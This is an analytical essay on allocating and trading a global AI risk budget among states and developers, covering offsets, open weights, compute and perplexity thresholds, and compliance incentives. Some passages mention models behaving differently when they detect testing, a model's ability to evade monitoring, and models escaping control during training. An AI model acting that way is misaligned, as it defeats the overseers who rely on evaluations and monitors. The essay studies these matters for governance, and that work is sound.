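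These schemes appeal mainly because computing is much easier to count than risk. But Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", and that developers might split their work into pieces too small to need a permit. The multiplier is meant to connect computing with danger, so an inaccurate multiplier can make a trade unsafe.

### Whether a unit of risk is the same in two hands

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In principle, a unit of risk is also the same whoever holds it, because a proper estimate already accounts for how careless the developer is. A careless buyer would use up its share faster. But regulators would be trading estimates of risk, and errors in those estimates would affect who buys.

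In the example of X and Y, suppose regulators have underestimated Y's risk by half. Without trading, each developer appears to create 0.3 points, but Y really creates 0.6, so the true total is 0.9. After Y buys 0.2 points from X, X creates 0.1 and Y really creates 1.0. The official total is still 0.6, but the true total has risen to 1.1. Y is also a likely buyer, because each unit of permitted risk lets it do twice as much dangerous work as regulators think. An open market would tend to move shares towards the developers whose risk is most underestimated.

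*Risk Contracts* tried to prevent this by charging the seller for the chance that the buyer would break the rules, but the charge was so high that almost nobody could trade. A milder method is an exchange rate. American water regulators often require more than one unit of reduction for each unit of pollution when they are unsure that two sources are equivalent. If Y had to buy 0.2 points to use 0.1, the true total in the example would stay at 0.9. Regulators wouldn't know the exact size of their error, but requiring extra points in every trade would leave some margin for mistakes, and they could require more from buyers with poor records.

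Trading can also change the total risk even when every estimate is right. Suppose X, Y and Z each create 0.2 percentage points of risk, and X and Z share a flaw that would make them fail together. The total is about 0.4 percent. If X sells its whole share to Y, whose failures are independent of Z's, the total rises to about 0.6 percent. This is still within a ceiling calculated by adding up the shares, but the trade has removed the overlap that kept the total lower.

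A sale can make the world safer if the seller leaves the race. In Gan's model, each company races harder when it has more competitors. Regulators might therefore want to encourage a weak developer to sell its whole share and leave frontier development, while examining other trades more strictly. They would also have to watch for one company buying so much that its rivals and its government could no longer restrain it.

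Trade is least likely to work between rival states. The United States already limits China's access to chips, so it would be very unlikely to sell China permission to build more dangerous systems. Both countries might still buy shares from states without frontier developers. Those sellers would need a way to verify how the buyers used the shares, since their own people would be exposed to the resulting risk.

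### Credit for making others safer

A developer can reduce risks it didn't create. It might publish a method for detecting deceptive models, or supply software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them. An offset would let the developer create more risk of its own in return.

There is a strong argument for rewarding safety work in some way, because everyone benefits from it but only whoever does it pays for it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers limiting each company's existential risk, for example to 1 percent a month, and warns that such limits may not reward research that helps only in the long run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 5 percent of its computing for safety. Moving more computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe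 in the model from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under milder assumptions. These numbers depend on the assumed link between research and safety.

Offsets would nevertheless work badly in a budget that already covers every developer, because more than one developer could use the same reduction. Suppose five developers each use a share of 0.2 percentage points, and one publishes a tool that reduces each rival's risk to 0.15. The total falls from 1 to 0.8. If the first developer receives a credit of 0.2 and uses it, the total returns to 1. But the tool has also freed 0.05 points of each rival's share. If the rivals use those too, the total reaches 1.2 and exceeds the ceiling. Rivals could instead give the first developer the freed shares in exchange for the tool, which would require no new credits.

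Credits could make more sense for reducing risks outside the budget, such as those from criminals or states that hadn't joined. Even there, Delegation Risk Framework points to three difficulties that AI offsets would share with carbon offsets. Officials would have to decide whether the safety measure would have happened anyway, whether its protection would last and whether it worked. A credit for research could also be used years before the research had prevented anything.

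It is often unclear whether a piece of work is safety research, since understanding a model better can also help a developer make it more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety work, so that they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work. Publication would be a sensible condition for any reward, though some work is dangerous to publish.

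### The HFC-23 affair

Offsets can encourage the harm they are supposed to reduce, as happened under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. The mechanism let companies and governments in countries with emission limits buy credits from projects in developing countries, which had no limits. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that the project had kept out of the atmosphere.

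Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the accounting rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits. Nineteen plants, mainly in China and India, received about half of the credits issued in the mechanism's early years.

A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, for example, might also produce 3 percent of that amount, or 300 tonnes, of the waste gas HFC-23. Destroying the gas would earn about 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each, and cost well under €1 per credit. If the operators improved the process to cut the waste gas to 2 percent, they would lose almost €12 million a year in credits. They therefore had a reason to keep making the gas, and to make more refrigerant than customers wanted.

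The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion for the credits, although rich countries could have funded the equipment and its operation directly for about €100 million. He also calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

The mechanism's officials had expected some abuse, so they excluded new plants and limited how much waste gas could earn credits. Lambert Schneider later found signs that some plants still adjusted their output to those limits. He and Anja Kollmuss also found that Russian plants in a sister scheme produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once more gas meant more credits. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

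An AI developer could exploit offsets in the same way. Suppose a model would create 2 percentage points of risk without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If the developer earned credit for the 1.9 points it removed, it could earn about twice as much by starting with a model that would create 4 points. Defensive AI raises a similar problem, since a model that finds security flaws for defenders can often find them for attackers. A company might increase attacks by releasing such a model, then claim credit for selling protection against them.

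This would be harder for officials to catch than it was with HFC-23. They could weigh the gas and compare a plant's output with its past records, but they would have to estimate how much risk a developer had removed by judging what might otherwise have happened. Even physical measurement did not guarantee honest reporting. Scientists who measured HFC-23 in the atmosphere found that emissions reached a record in 2018, after China and India had reported destroying nearly all of theirs.

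A safer rule would give developers no credit for removing dangers they had created, and would pay for other safety work in money. Wara thought rich countries should have dealt with HFC-23 in the same way. If a government overpaid for a safety tool, it would waste some of its budget, but granting too many risk allowances for the tool would put everyone in more danger.

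## Dividing a state's share among developers and systems

A government has to divide its state's share of the risk budget among the companies and state laboratories whose systems use it up. It has more power over these developers than it had in negotiations with other states, since it can pass laws, inspect companies and switch off a data centre. It also faces new problems, because one training run might need more than any developer's share, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has let people download it.

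Suppose a state holds 0.4 percentage points of a 1 percent ceiling that runs for ten years. It keeps 0.1 points in reserve for newcomers and mistakes, and gives three developers 0.1 points each. A developer that spreads its share evenly over the ten years is allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If it divides that equally between two models, and then divides each model's allowance equally among cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, each of the six parts is about 1 in 60,000 a year. NASA's engineers divided their limits for Mars missions into similarly tiny parts and could rarely test whether they had met each one.

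### A developer's own risk budget

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a similar division inside a single company. A developer's risk tolerance is the level of risk it commits not to exceed, and they suggest that the developer treat this as a "budget" to divide among different capabilities. A company that wants its model to write better software, for example, could allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, because coding ability also helps attackers. Experts would advise on the split, considering each capability's benefits and the model's purpose. In principle regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, but Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own in the meantime.

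Engineers can't use a probability as a design specification, so the company has to translate its risk tolerance into things they can measure. The capability threshold becomes a score on a test. The safeguard threshold specifies how well the company's protections must work once a model reaches that score. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it has to halt development until it can.

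The link between them comes from a risk model, which breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a probability. Experts might be asked, for instance, which hacking task an AI system would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A simplified version with invented figures shows how the thresholds follow. If criminals try 40 times a year to use a model for an attack on this scale, then

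yearly risk ≈ 40 × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack then succeeds.

| Score on the hacking test | Chance that an attack succeeds with the model's help | Attempts that may get past the safeguards if the tolerance is 1% a year | The same if the tolerance is 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 80% | 10% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 800 |

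If the best available safeguards let through 1 attempt in 100, a company with a 1 percent tolerance can build a model that scores 60 percent. With half that tolerance, it has to stop between 40 and 60 percent. A smaller share therefore means a less capable model unless the safeguards improve. Campos and colleagues expect this to happen usually, because developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks and can mainly vary how capable their models are.

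They also acknowledge that nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence. This would be even harder for a global budget. The Delphi survey used $100 billion as one example of a catastrophe, which is 200 times their $500 million, and experts have far less experience of events that large.

Splitting the budget by capability also ignores how capabilities combine. A model that is good at both hacking and deceiving people may be more dangerous than the two separate estimates suggest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies its method to cyberattacks, notes that a risk model can capture such interactions. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and warns that the total can stay within the limit even when one part exceeds its share, if another part uses less than its own. This does little harm if one company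 owns all three, but if different companies supply them, a careless supplier can exceed its share without breaking the overall limit because a careful one stays below its own. Like the states, a company dividing its budget would also need a reserve for joint effects.

### Limits for each system

A government might prefer to give every AI system the same limit instead of setting a budget for each company. Officials would not have to compare companies, and a new company could start without reducing its rivals' limits. But the total risk would grow with the number of systems, as it does in aviation. The table shows the total risk, assuming that every model exactly meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and that the models fail independently.

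| Models in use | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each model carried a risk of 0.1 percentage points, ten models would use up a 1 percent ceiling for the whole world, and the state in the earlier example, with its 0.4 points, would have room for four. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one system, since a company may update a model every few weeks, sell adapted versions of it and run many copies. Most versions probably share the same flaws, so adding up their risks would exaggerate the total. But treating them all as one system could miss some of the risk, because a criminal who fails with one version may succeed with the next.

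Nuclear regulators have the same problem with limits per reactor. They commonly aim for at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year at an existing reactor, and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. The world has roughly 440 reactors. If each exactly met the target for existing reactors, one would suffer severe core damage about every 23 years. If the fleet tripled under that target, the interval would fall to less than 8 years. If the 880 added reactors met the stricter target instead, it would be about 19 years. A stricter limit for new reactors can therefore prevent most of the increase in risk. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because new models, unlike new reactors, can usually do more than older ones, including more harm.

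Radiation protection deals with the number of sources more directly. Under the international recommendations that most countries follow, a member of the public should receive a total of no more than 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year from all regulated sources, apart from medical treatment. Regulators hold any single source to a fraction of that, often 0.3 millisieverts, because someone may live near several. Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts each stay within the limit, but a fourth would exceed it.

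The rule works because the dose from each site falls with distance, so hardly anyone receives the full amount from four sites. But distance gives no protection against a global AI catastrophe. If regulators held each developer to 30 percent of the ceiling, four developers using their full allowances would bring the total to 1.2 times the ceiling, so regulators would also need to keep a running total.

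A limit per source is still useful because it reduces the effect of a mistaken risk estimate. If one developer holds all 0.4 points of a state's share and regulators have underestimated its risk tenfold, the true risk is 4 points. If four developers hold 0.1 points each and regulators have underestimated one of them tenfold, the total is 1.3 points. Radiation regulators also treat 0.3 millisieverts as an upper bound and expect operators to go lower where they reasonably can. A state could likewise require a developer with a share of 0.1 points to cut its risk to 0.02 if that would cost little.

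### A training run too large to split

A developer with a share of 0.1 points may want to train a model that would create 0.25 points of risk. Halving the training run wouldn't halve the risk, because the smaller run might produce a model just short of the dangerous ability, with almost none of the risk and perhaps little of the benefit. If the developer bought the extra 0.15 points from its two rivals, they would have 0.05 points left between them for the rest of the decade.

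The government could instead keep the whole 0.3 points and license projects one at a time. Officials could prefer a run meant for medical research to one meant for a shopping assistant, which a fixed share doesn't allow. They would have to subtract each licence from the total, or licensing would limit only the risk from each system, not the total. They would also have to avoid favouring whoever applies first. If they approve a run of 0.15 points in January, they won't have enough left for a run of 0.25 in June, even if it is the better project. Comparing all applications once a year would solve this but delay some projects.

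Officials should decide on a licence before training starts, when the company has less to lose from a refusal. Campos and colleagues argue that most of the work can be done then. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing and data used in training, to predict which capability thresholds it is likely to cross. These predictions can be wrong, so the licence would need conditions for stopping a run that turns out more dangerous than expected.

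Developers could also take turns. This suits an annual limit, because only one large run may fit in a year. Under a cumulative budget, three runs of 0.1 points use 0.3 points in any order, unless later developers learn from earlier ones. If they learn enough from each run to cut the risk of the next by a third, the three runs use about 0.21 points. Taking turns would also give developers less reason to race. However, the first developer would get a stronger model years before its rivals, and might use it to widen its lead. The others would probably accept this only if they got access to that model or a share of its income.

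The remaining possibility is a single international project. Three independent runs at 0.25 points each create about 0.75 points of risk, while one joint run creates 0.25. The reduction is smaller if the separate runs would all have had the same flaw. Several states could each contribute part of their share, so no state would have to cover all of the run's risk from its own.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rival powers can build something together. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each. The project is many years behind schedule. ITER gives no member much immediate power over the rest, but a jointly built AI model that could break into any member's computer networks would, so the members would have to agree on who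 may use it and for what. A member could also leave the AI project with what it had learned and start its own.

### Models that cross borders

A company based in state A may train a model in a data centre in state B and run it on servers in state C for customers worldwide. Governments usually count carbon emissions where the fuel is burned. AI risk has no such single location, because a model might escape control during training in B, thieves might copy it from the servers in C, and its flaws may come from engineers' decisions in A.

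The law on harm that has already happened is no clearer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled. A court can take years to decide such a question after the damage is done, whereas a risk budget has to assign responsibility before the model is used.

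Counting all of a model's risk against the state where it is trained would be simple, but a developer could then choose to train in a state that had not used up its share, much as shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia. Dividing the risk among the states where each stage takes place would be fairer. A model with a total risk of 0.05 points might count for 0.02 in state A, 0.01 in state B and 0.02 in state C. Each state would then argue that more of the risk belonged to the others, and some of it might not be counted against any state.

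Space law avoids such gaps by making more than one state responsible. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory for it counts as a launching state, and launching states are jointly liable for damage. The country that suffers the damage doesn't have to work out which state was most at fault. If states copied this rule for a risk budget and counted the full 0.05 points against each of the three states, they would record 0.15 points in total and use up the budget too soon.

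A better rule would assign the whole risk to the state that can order the developer to stop, usually the developer's home state. Other states would agree not to train or run any model that lacked a recorded share. The developer would then gain nothing by moving its servers, but it might still gain by moving its headquarters, so the parties would need to look at where its owners and senior engineers actually work.

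### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses the challenges of these open-weight models separately from developers' safeguards, many of which depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers uses up its share only while the service runs. Suppose the model adds 0.005 points of risk a year. If the developer withdraws it after two years, it has used 0.01 points. If it instead publishes the weights with eight years of the budget period left, the same yearly risk adds up to 0.04 points. Users can also remove the safeguards from published weights. If that triples the risk, the total is 0.12 points, which exceeds the developer's entire share of 0.1.

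The developer should have to cover the whole period's risk on the day of release, because it can't reduce the risk later. Old copies would still be in circulation when the next period begins, so states would have to set aside part of that period's budget for them before dividing the rest.

The risk from an old model can also change. Better defences may make it nearly harmless, but Campos and colleagues point out that new tools can make a finished model more capable without further training. If another company adapts the weights into something more dangerous, the added risk should count against that company. The original developer should still answer for adaptations it could have foreseen.

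Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication. If releasing a model would use 0.12 points and there is a 5 percent chance that someone steals and spreads its weights, the developer should count 0.006 points for theft from the start. Spending on security to lower that chance would then free part of the developer's share for other work.

### What officials could measure

All of these rules require someone to know how much risk a model creates, such as 0.05 points. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so officials would have to estimate it or measure a proxy.

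Risk estimates have the advantage of being in the same units as the ceiling. They also let experts who disagree about the total find the step in the risk model where they differ. But they leave out any danger that nobody thought to model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant or an aircraft might fail, but that this isn't true of frontier AI.

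Training compute is much easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look, but consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were based on the assumption that AI becomes more capable through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that do more of their reasoning when someone uses them.

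New figures have strengthened that warning. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. South Korean law and the Chinese standards framework would therefore not single them out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Since June, Anthropic has suggested lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations.

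The disclosure also matters for agreements that would rely on monitoring data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called it really bad news for most of them, because unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that the strongest Claude models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the outlook depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that new methods in 2026 had cut the compute requirement to about a third. If so, a developer could have stayed within a fixed compute limit and still built a model that would have required three times the limit a year earlier.

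Capability tests measure something closer to the risk itself than compute does, and Koessler and colleagues consider them a better proxy. But they show what a model can do under test conditions, and the risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well others can defend themselves. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Test scores are also hard to use in a budget because they don't add up. Two models that each solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks may create twice the risk of one, or hardly any more.

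### The perplexity proposal

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the *i*-th piece of a text that is *N* pieces long, then

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ].

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity, about 0.69 in that case, is called the loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

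On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

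Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's as a way to preserve human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan doesn't specify the first limit, any penalty or who would check compliance.

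Like any limit per system, this one would not cap the total, and it would also need a common way of scoring. Companies split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140, a model that splits the passage into 140 tokens scores 1.0 per token and one that splits it into 200 scores 0.7, so the second would look much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard. Scores would still not be comparable if companies used different test text.

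A better score doesn't always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On a test with two options per question, one model might always give the right answer a probability of 60 percent. Its first choice is then always correct, and its perplexity is 1.67. Another model might give the right answer 99 percent on nine questions out of ten and 40 percent on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, yet has a better (lower) perplexity of 1.11.

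A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining. Much of a model's practical ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

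Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details. The first drawback is that loss misses a stage of training, which Kaplan illustrated with four OpenAI models and Anthropic's internal score for overall ability.

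| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily manipulate it if it set out to. Finally, Kaplan objected that developers held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give a model aims its makers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

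Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of the danger, and measuring research speed would also detect progress that a limit on finished models would miss. But the limits would still apply to one developer at a time, and officials could not add up Kaplan's measures because they have no common unit.

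### Turning a measurement into a share

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a combined figure that officials could at least add up. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and reach. A model with 10²⁶ operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10²⁵. If its developer connects it to many more services and its reach rises to 0.8, the combined figure quadruples without any new training, and officials record the change. A small minimum for reach keeps a powerful model in a sealed laboratory from counting as harmless.

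However, the scales are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. If the most widely used model doubles its reach, every other model's reach score halves, even though those models are as dangerous as before. The figure was designed to compare models with one another, so officials would need fixed scales to use it for a fixed ceiling.

Officials would also need a rate for converting the score into probability. They might decide, for example, that a model with a given score and given safeguards uses 0.02 points a year, so a developer with a share of 0.1 could run one such model for five years. The rate would be as uncertain as any other risk estimate, but officials would set it once for a whole class of models and apply it to every developer. A company could then no longer gain by producing a low estimate of its own.

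The conversion rate would have to change as algorithms improved and attackers became more skilled. If officials raised it from 0.02 to 0.05 points a year, the developer's five years would shrink to two, and a state whose companies built that kind of model would lose more than half of what its share had allowed. States would therefore bargain as hard over conversion rates as over shares, and would have to agree in advance on who may revise the rates and on what evidence.

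## Incentives to keep or break an agreed division

A division of the risk budget can be stable in two senses. In the first, no state or group has to answer for more risk than it would create alone, so nobody has a fair complaint. In the second, nobody can gain by leaving or cheating. A division can easily be stable in the first sense but not the second. An agreement that is stable in the second sense is *self-enforcing*, meaning that it holds with no outside authority to compel the parties. An AI risk budget would need to be self-enforcing, since no court can force a great power to keep its companies within a limit.

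### A private gain and a shared danger

Suppose five developers each hold a share of 0.2 percentage points under a 1 percent ceiling. Any of them could skip safety work, double its risk to 0.4 points and earn an extra $10 billion. In a catastrophe, each would lose everything, worth $2 trillion. The extra 0.2 points therefore cost the cheating developer an average of 0.002 × $2 trillion, or $4 billion, leaving it with an expected net gain of $6 billion. Each of the other four also loses $4 billion on average and gets nothing in return.

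| Rivals that exceed their shares | Result for a developer that keeps to its share | Result if it exceeds its share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$6 billion |
| Two | −$8 billion | −$2 billion |
| All four | −$16 billion | −$10 billion |

A developer is $6 billion better off if it cheats, whatever the others do. But if all five cheat, each is $10 billion worse off than if all had complied, and the total risk doubles to 2 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public's losses, which would be far larger.

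More generally, if exceeding a share brings a private gain B and adds a probability Δ of a catastrophe in which the party itself would lose L, cheating pays whenever

B > Δ × L.

Suppose breaking the agreement gains a party B and raises the probability of catastrophe by Δ. The group would want to prevent the breach whenever B is smaller than Δ times everyone's total losses. If B is also larger than Δ times each party's own loss, every party wants the agreement but also wants to break it.

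This may be why company leaders can sincerely support a joint slowdown while their companies keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for "pacing the frontier", and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Companies do sometimes hold back alone. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. But a company gives up much less in a pause it can end at any time than in keeping to a share for ten years.

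### When a party fears for its own survival

The result changes if the party has more to lose. A state that valued its own survival at $10 trillion would lose an average of $20 billion from the extra 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice what it would gain by cheating. It would keep to its share even if every rival cheated. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a value of $5 trillion. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe states that would keep to their share regardless as a "privileged group", with enough at stake and enough resources to provide safety whatever others contribute.

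Fear of losing to a rival can undo the incentive to comply. Suppose a state that keeps to its share while a rival exceeds theirs loses another $15 billion, because the rival gains a military or commercial lead. If everyone else complies, cheating still costs the state a net $10 billion. But if a rival cheats, cheating too avoids the $15 billion loss and leaves the state $5 billion better off than complying. Universal compliance and universal cheating are then both stable, and which one the parties reach depends on what they expect of one another.

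*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. The paper distinguishes four "strategic worlds". If catastrophe seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it seems mild compared with losing, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth world, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

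These results are less encouraging for a risk budget than for a complete halt. A state that exceeds its share by 0.2 points adds only a seventy-fifth of the 15 percent risk in the model, so it would have to fear catastrophe 75 times as much to be equally deterred. Each party also acts on its own estimate of the risk. Even if one of the five values survival at $10 trillion, it will cheat if it believes its extra work adds 0.02 points instead of 0.2, because it then expects to lose only $2 billion. The party with the lowest risk estimate is therefore likely to break the agreement first.

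Fear of catastrophe deters a party only if its own restraint lowers the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the loss from a disaster counts equally against a competitor's two options, moving first and letting a rival do so. The loss therefore cancels out when the competitor compares them, and only the advantage of moving first affects its decision. A state that believes its rival will build the dangerous system anyway faces the same choice, however much it fears the outcome.

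### How many parties can hold an agreement together

The best-known result on self-enforcing treaties comes from environmental economics. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do anyway. He also explained the reasoning, with a worked example, in a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

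The example has ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. Every unit cut benefits all ten equally, while the country that makes the cut pays for it, and each further unit costs more than the last. If *Q* is the total cut and *qᵢ* is country *i*'s own, its net benefit is

wQ − cqᵢ²/2.

Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group, while each country outside it chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The results below use *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25.

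| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 (stable) | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A fourth country would get a benefit of 5,600 inside the treaty but already gets 6,200 outside, so the treaty stops at three members and captures only 12 percent of the possible gain. If all ten countries joined, any one of them could raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The others would then make smaller cuts, because they would no longer count its interests, but this punishment is too weak to deter it from leaving.

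Because countries deal with one another repeatedly, a threat to abandon the treaty forever after one violation could in theory keep any number of them in compliance. Barrett doubted this threat because once someone had cheated, the others would do better to forgive and start again, and everybody would know this in advance. When he allowed only punishments that the others would want to carry out, the size of a workable agreement was again limited, and it was smallest where cooperation would bring the largest gains.

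The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), Barrett found that three countries are too many for cooperation on some problems, while 200 are not too many on others. The finding that small groups do better is more dependable, and it is good news for AI. Under the same formula with five countries instead of ten, the stable treaty still has three members but captures 45 percent of the possible gain. With only two or three countries, all of them join.

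Two of Barrett's assumptions fit AI badly, though. He assumes that countries can see what the others do, but an AI developer can hide a training run or a skipped test. He also assumes that when a country leaves the agreement, the other members punish it by polluting more, which they can later reverse. States that punished an AI developer by taking more risk themselves might cause the catastrophe they had agreed to avoid.

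### Experiments with a common threshold

Pollution in Barrett's example does gradual harm, whereas the threat of a sudden disaster might give people a stronger reason to cooperate. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this with real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability they knew beforehand.

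| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached the target | Kept by a player who pays €20 and succeeds | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Half of the groups failed even when the chance of loss was 90 percent and paying was plainly worthwhile. When the chance was 10 percent, the players were right not to pay, judged by their own earnings. A risk budget requires effort to prevent a loss with a probability much lower than 10 percent, so the parties must value what they could lose at far more than the equivalent of €40.

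In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), four hundred students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, players negotiated by proposing a group target and pledging an amount, neither of which was binding.

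When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it, and also knowing the exact size of the loss made no difference. In the other 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid, and none avoided the loss. In the basic version of this treatment, players proposed an average of 166 chips, more than players who knew the threshold proposed, but bought only 77. Four in five paid less than they had pledged.

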